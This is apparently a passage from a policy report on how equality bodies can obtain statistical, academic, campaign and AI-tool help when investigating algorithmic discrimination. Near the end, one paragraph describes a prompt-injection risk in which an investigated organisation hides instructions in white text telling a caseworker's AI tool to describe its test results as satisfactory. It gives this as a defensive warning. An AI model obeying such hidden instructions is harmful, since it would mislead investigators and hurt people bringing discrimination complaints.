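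Statistics offices can help equality bodies when an organisation does not record ethnic origin. Suppose a benefits agency's software selects 1,000 of 20,000 applicants for a fraud check. If national law allows, the agency could send both lists to the statistics office, which could match them to its own records on country of birth. The office might find that 5,000 of the applicants were born abroad, including 450 of those selected. The software would then have selected 9% of people born abroad and about 3.7% of everyone else (550 of 15,000). The equality body would receive only the totals, so it would not have to hold anyone's sensitive data.

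**Universities and non-profit organisations.** In the AI Equality by Design project, professors advised on individual cases of AI and discrimination. Shrishak and Pénicaud suggest that equality bodies may have to seek government, research or litigation funding to pay for such advice. One body can sometimes fund guidance for many, as Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency did with Mittelstadt's guide to the AI Act, which Equinet published for its 47 member organisations. To have a particular system examined, a body could instead turn to a non-profit auditor such as Algorithm Audit, whose 2024 analysis of checks on Dutch student grants found bias involving students with a non-European migration background.

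Academic status does not guarantee independence. The professor who reported on the exam software, for example, worked for the accused university. A body that receives such a report should ask who chose the data and whether the author could have published an unfavourable result.

**Campaign groups** often have technical skills and are willing to spend years on one system. In France, La Quadrature du Net used freedom-of-information law to obtain the code of older versions of a model that the family benefits agency uses to select people for checks, but the agency blacked out parts of the lists of inputs. Campaigners have since taken the agency to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, alleging discrimination by sex, age, disability and family status. In Belgium, Unia supported a disabled person and a group of accessibility organisations in a lawsuit over cars that automatically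 check for parking violations.

The accused organisation will point out that the campaigners wanted to find discrimination. An equality body can prepare for this by asking the campaigners for every test they ran, including those that found nothing, which a lawyer can do without statistical training. The number of tests matters because running 20 independent tests on a fair system, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20).

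How fast these helpers can work depends heavily on access. Global Witness had its evidence after about a week because anyone can buy advertisements on Facebook. The journalists in Rotterdam needed almost two years just to obtain their material. An equality body's power to demand data may therefore save an outside expert more time than a larger budget would.

### Should a body hire its own specialist?

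One argument against hiring a specialist is that an equality body may have too few cases about algorithms to keep one busy. Suppose a body handles six such cases a year, and each takes a specialist 15 days. That is 90 days' work, less than half of a working year of about 210 days. Three such bodies together would have 270 days' work, enough to occupy one specialist full-time and leave about 60 days for paid outside help.

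The real numbers may be even smaller. The Finnish summary in Xenidis's report mentions only one well-known judgment on automated decisions and discrimination, the 2018 credit-scoring case. But using low case numbers to argue against hiring a specialist is partly circular, because a body that cannot recognise algorithmic discrimination will find few cases. A specialist with time to spare could look for patterns in old complaints or check which public agencies use similar software.

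Equinet's standards call for competitive salaries, but an equality body on public pay scales will struggle to compete with banks and technology companies for technical specialists. If it hires only one, that person has nobody to check their work, and the body may have to rebuild its expertise when they leave.

The required skills also change. Someone who understood Rotterdam's 500 decision trees in 2021 would now need to know how to test language models whose answers vary with the wording of a question. A shared team can cover more of these skills than one person.

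Outside specialists help only if someone consults them. New York's consumer department did not consult the city's own technology office when it reviewed hiring audits, though it needed someone who could recognise doubtful data in an audit.

A body also needs to be able to judge the help it receives. In the exam software case, the Dutch Institute already had two conflicting analyses, and a third would not necessarily have helped a panel of lawyers choose between them. A statistician on staff could have explained where the two analyses disagreed and what further evidence to ask for.

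In-house staff also carry knowledge from one case to the next. Someone who had worked on the Finnish credit scoring case, for example, would know which records to request from the next lender. An outside expert might know this too, but may be working for that lender by then.

Most small equality bodies and ombudsmen should probably start with a go-between instead of a technologist. This permanent member of staff, who could be a lawyer, would learn enough statistics and computing to recognise a technical problem, and a shared team would do the analysis under an agreement with the body. A body that regularly analyses large datasets, as the Dutch Institute did in the childcare benefits affair, has a much stronger case for hiring its own data scientists.

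The most important job of this person would be to turn a complaint into a question that an expert can answer. If an equality body asks a data scientist whether recruitment software is "biased", the answer will depend on the data scientist's definition. It would do better to write something like this:

- Among applicants who had the required licence, how often did the software shortlist women with a career break, and how often everyone else?
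- How uncertain is the difference, given the number of people?
- Does the gap remain if the test changes only the career break?
- What further data could change your answer?

The expert can then concentrate on the measurements, while the equality body decides whether the resulting difference is discrimination.

### AI tools as reading aids

A caseworker can now give an AI tool a file of several hundred pages and ask which groups the provider tested, what "predictive parity" means, or whether the instructions for use contradict the test results. The better tools can also write and run code to calculate selection rates and confidence intervals from a spreadsheet. The AI Act's new requirement for a "machine-readable format" is therefore more useful to non-technical bodies, because a caseworker's software can read the file even if the caseworker finds it difficult.

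According to the preambles of the EU's two directives on equality bodies, these bodies should have the resources to use automated systems in their own work, as well as to assess other organisations' systems. Shrishak and Pénicaud suggest using such tools to detect patterns across complaints, if bodies choose and evaluate them carefully. Public authorities in Finland already use Microsoft's Copilot to help draft documents and take notes, and Helsinki has been piloting a tool that sorts customers' feedback. Grouping complaints about the same employer or agency is a similar task and could help with the problem that Unia described.

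AI tools can also help a body prepare for a dispute between experts. A caseworker could give a tool the university's statistical report on the exam software and ask for the best objections to it, then the university's best replies. A good tool would probably flag that the report compared one student with her classmates instead of comparing groups. Asking for both matters because a caseworker who asks only how a report is wrong will usually get a list of faults, whether or not they are serious.

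The tool may produce a false statement about the file, such as that the provider tested for age when it did not. A caseworker can catch this by asking for the page and reading it. Omissions are much harder to notice, for example if the tool misses a footnote about the provider leaving part-time workers out of the test.

A body can measure both kinds of error before it relies on a tool. It could run the tool on files that a specialist has already reviewed and count how many of the specialist's findings the tool also makes. It could also check a random sample of the tool's factual statements against the pages. If all 59 statements in a sample are correct, the body can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate on similar files is below about 5% (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). It would have to repeat the check after a major update. Even with a low error rate, a single mistake, such as a wrong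 figure for women with career breaks, could decide a case.

No tool can find information that the organisation kept out of the file. An AI assistant given only Social Services' first reply in the Robodebt investigation would have seen the favourable legal advice and might have summarised it convincingly.

The organisation under scrutiny writes most of the documentation that a body's AI tool would read, so it could hide instructions telling the tool to describe the test results as satisfactory, for instance in white text on a white page. A careful body would convert files to plain text and check for such passages before using the tool. A simpler conflict of interest arises if the tool's provider is the company under investigation, or supplies the model inside the software complained about.

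Confidentiality may limit the use of AI tools more than their mistakes do. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets in a provider's file, and a complaint may contain details of someone's health, religion or ethnic origin. A caseworker who pastes such material into a public chatbot could break the law.

Shrishak and Pénicaud go further and argue that cloud services from American companies cannot count as secure for this work. They cite US surveillance laws, and reports that Microsoft may have cancelled an email account belonging to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court after US sanctions. Foreign authorities might read a body's data, or the body might suddenly lose access to its own files. Encryption and backups can reduce these risks, but encryption helps less with an AI service than with storage, because the service normally has to decrypt a document to read it.

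A body can avoid sending files to an outside company by running a model on its own computers or on a secure government server. Many capable models, though not the strongest, can be downloaded, but the body would need someone to install and maintain the system. A small ombudsman's office could hardly justify this cost for a few cases a year. Shrishak and Pénicaud propose that equality bodies develop or buy investigative tools together, and cite the European Data Protection Board's website-auditing tool as a precedent. A shared reading tool could come with test files and published error rates, so that each body need not repeat the evaluation.

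However the body sets up the tool, a staff member should recalculate any important figure and read the original passage before using either in a decision. The company is likely to ask how the body reached its conclusion, and a court may too.
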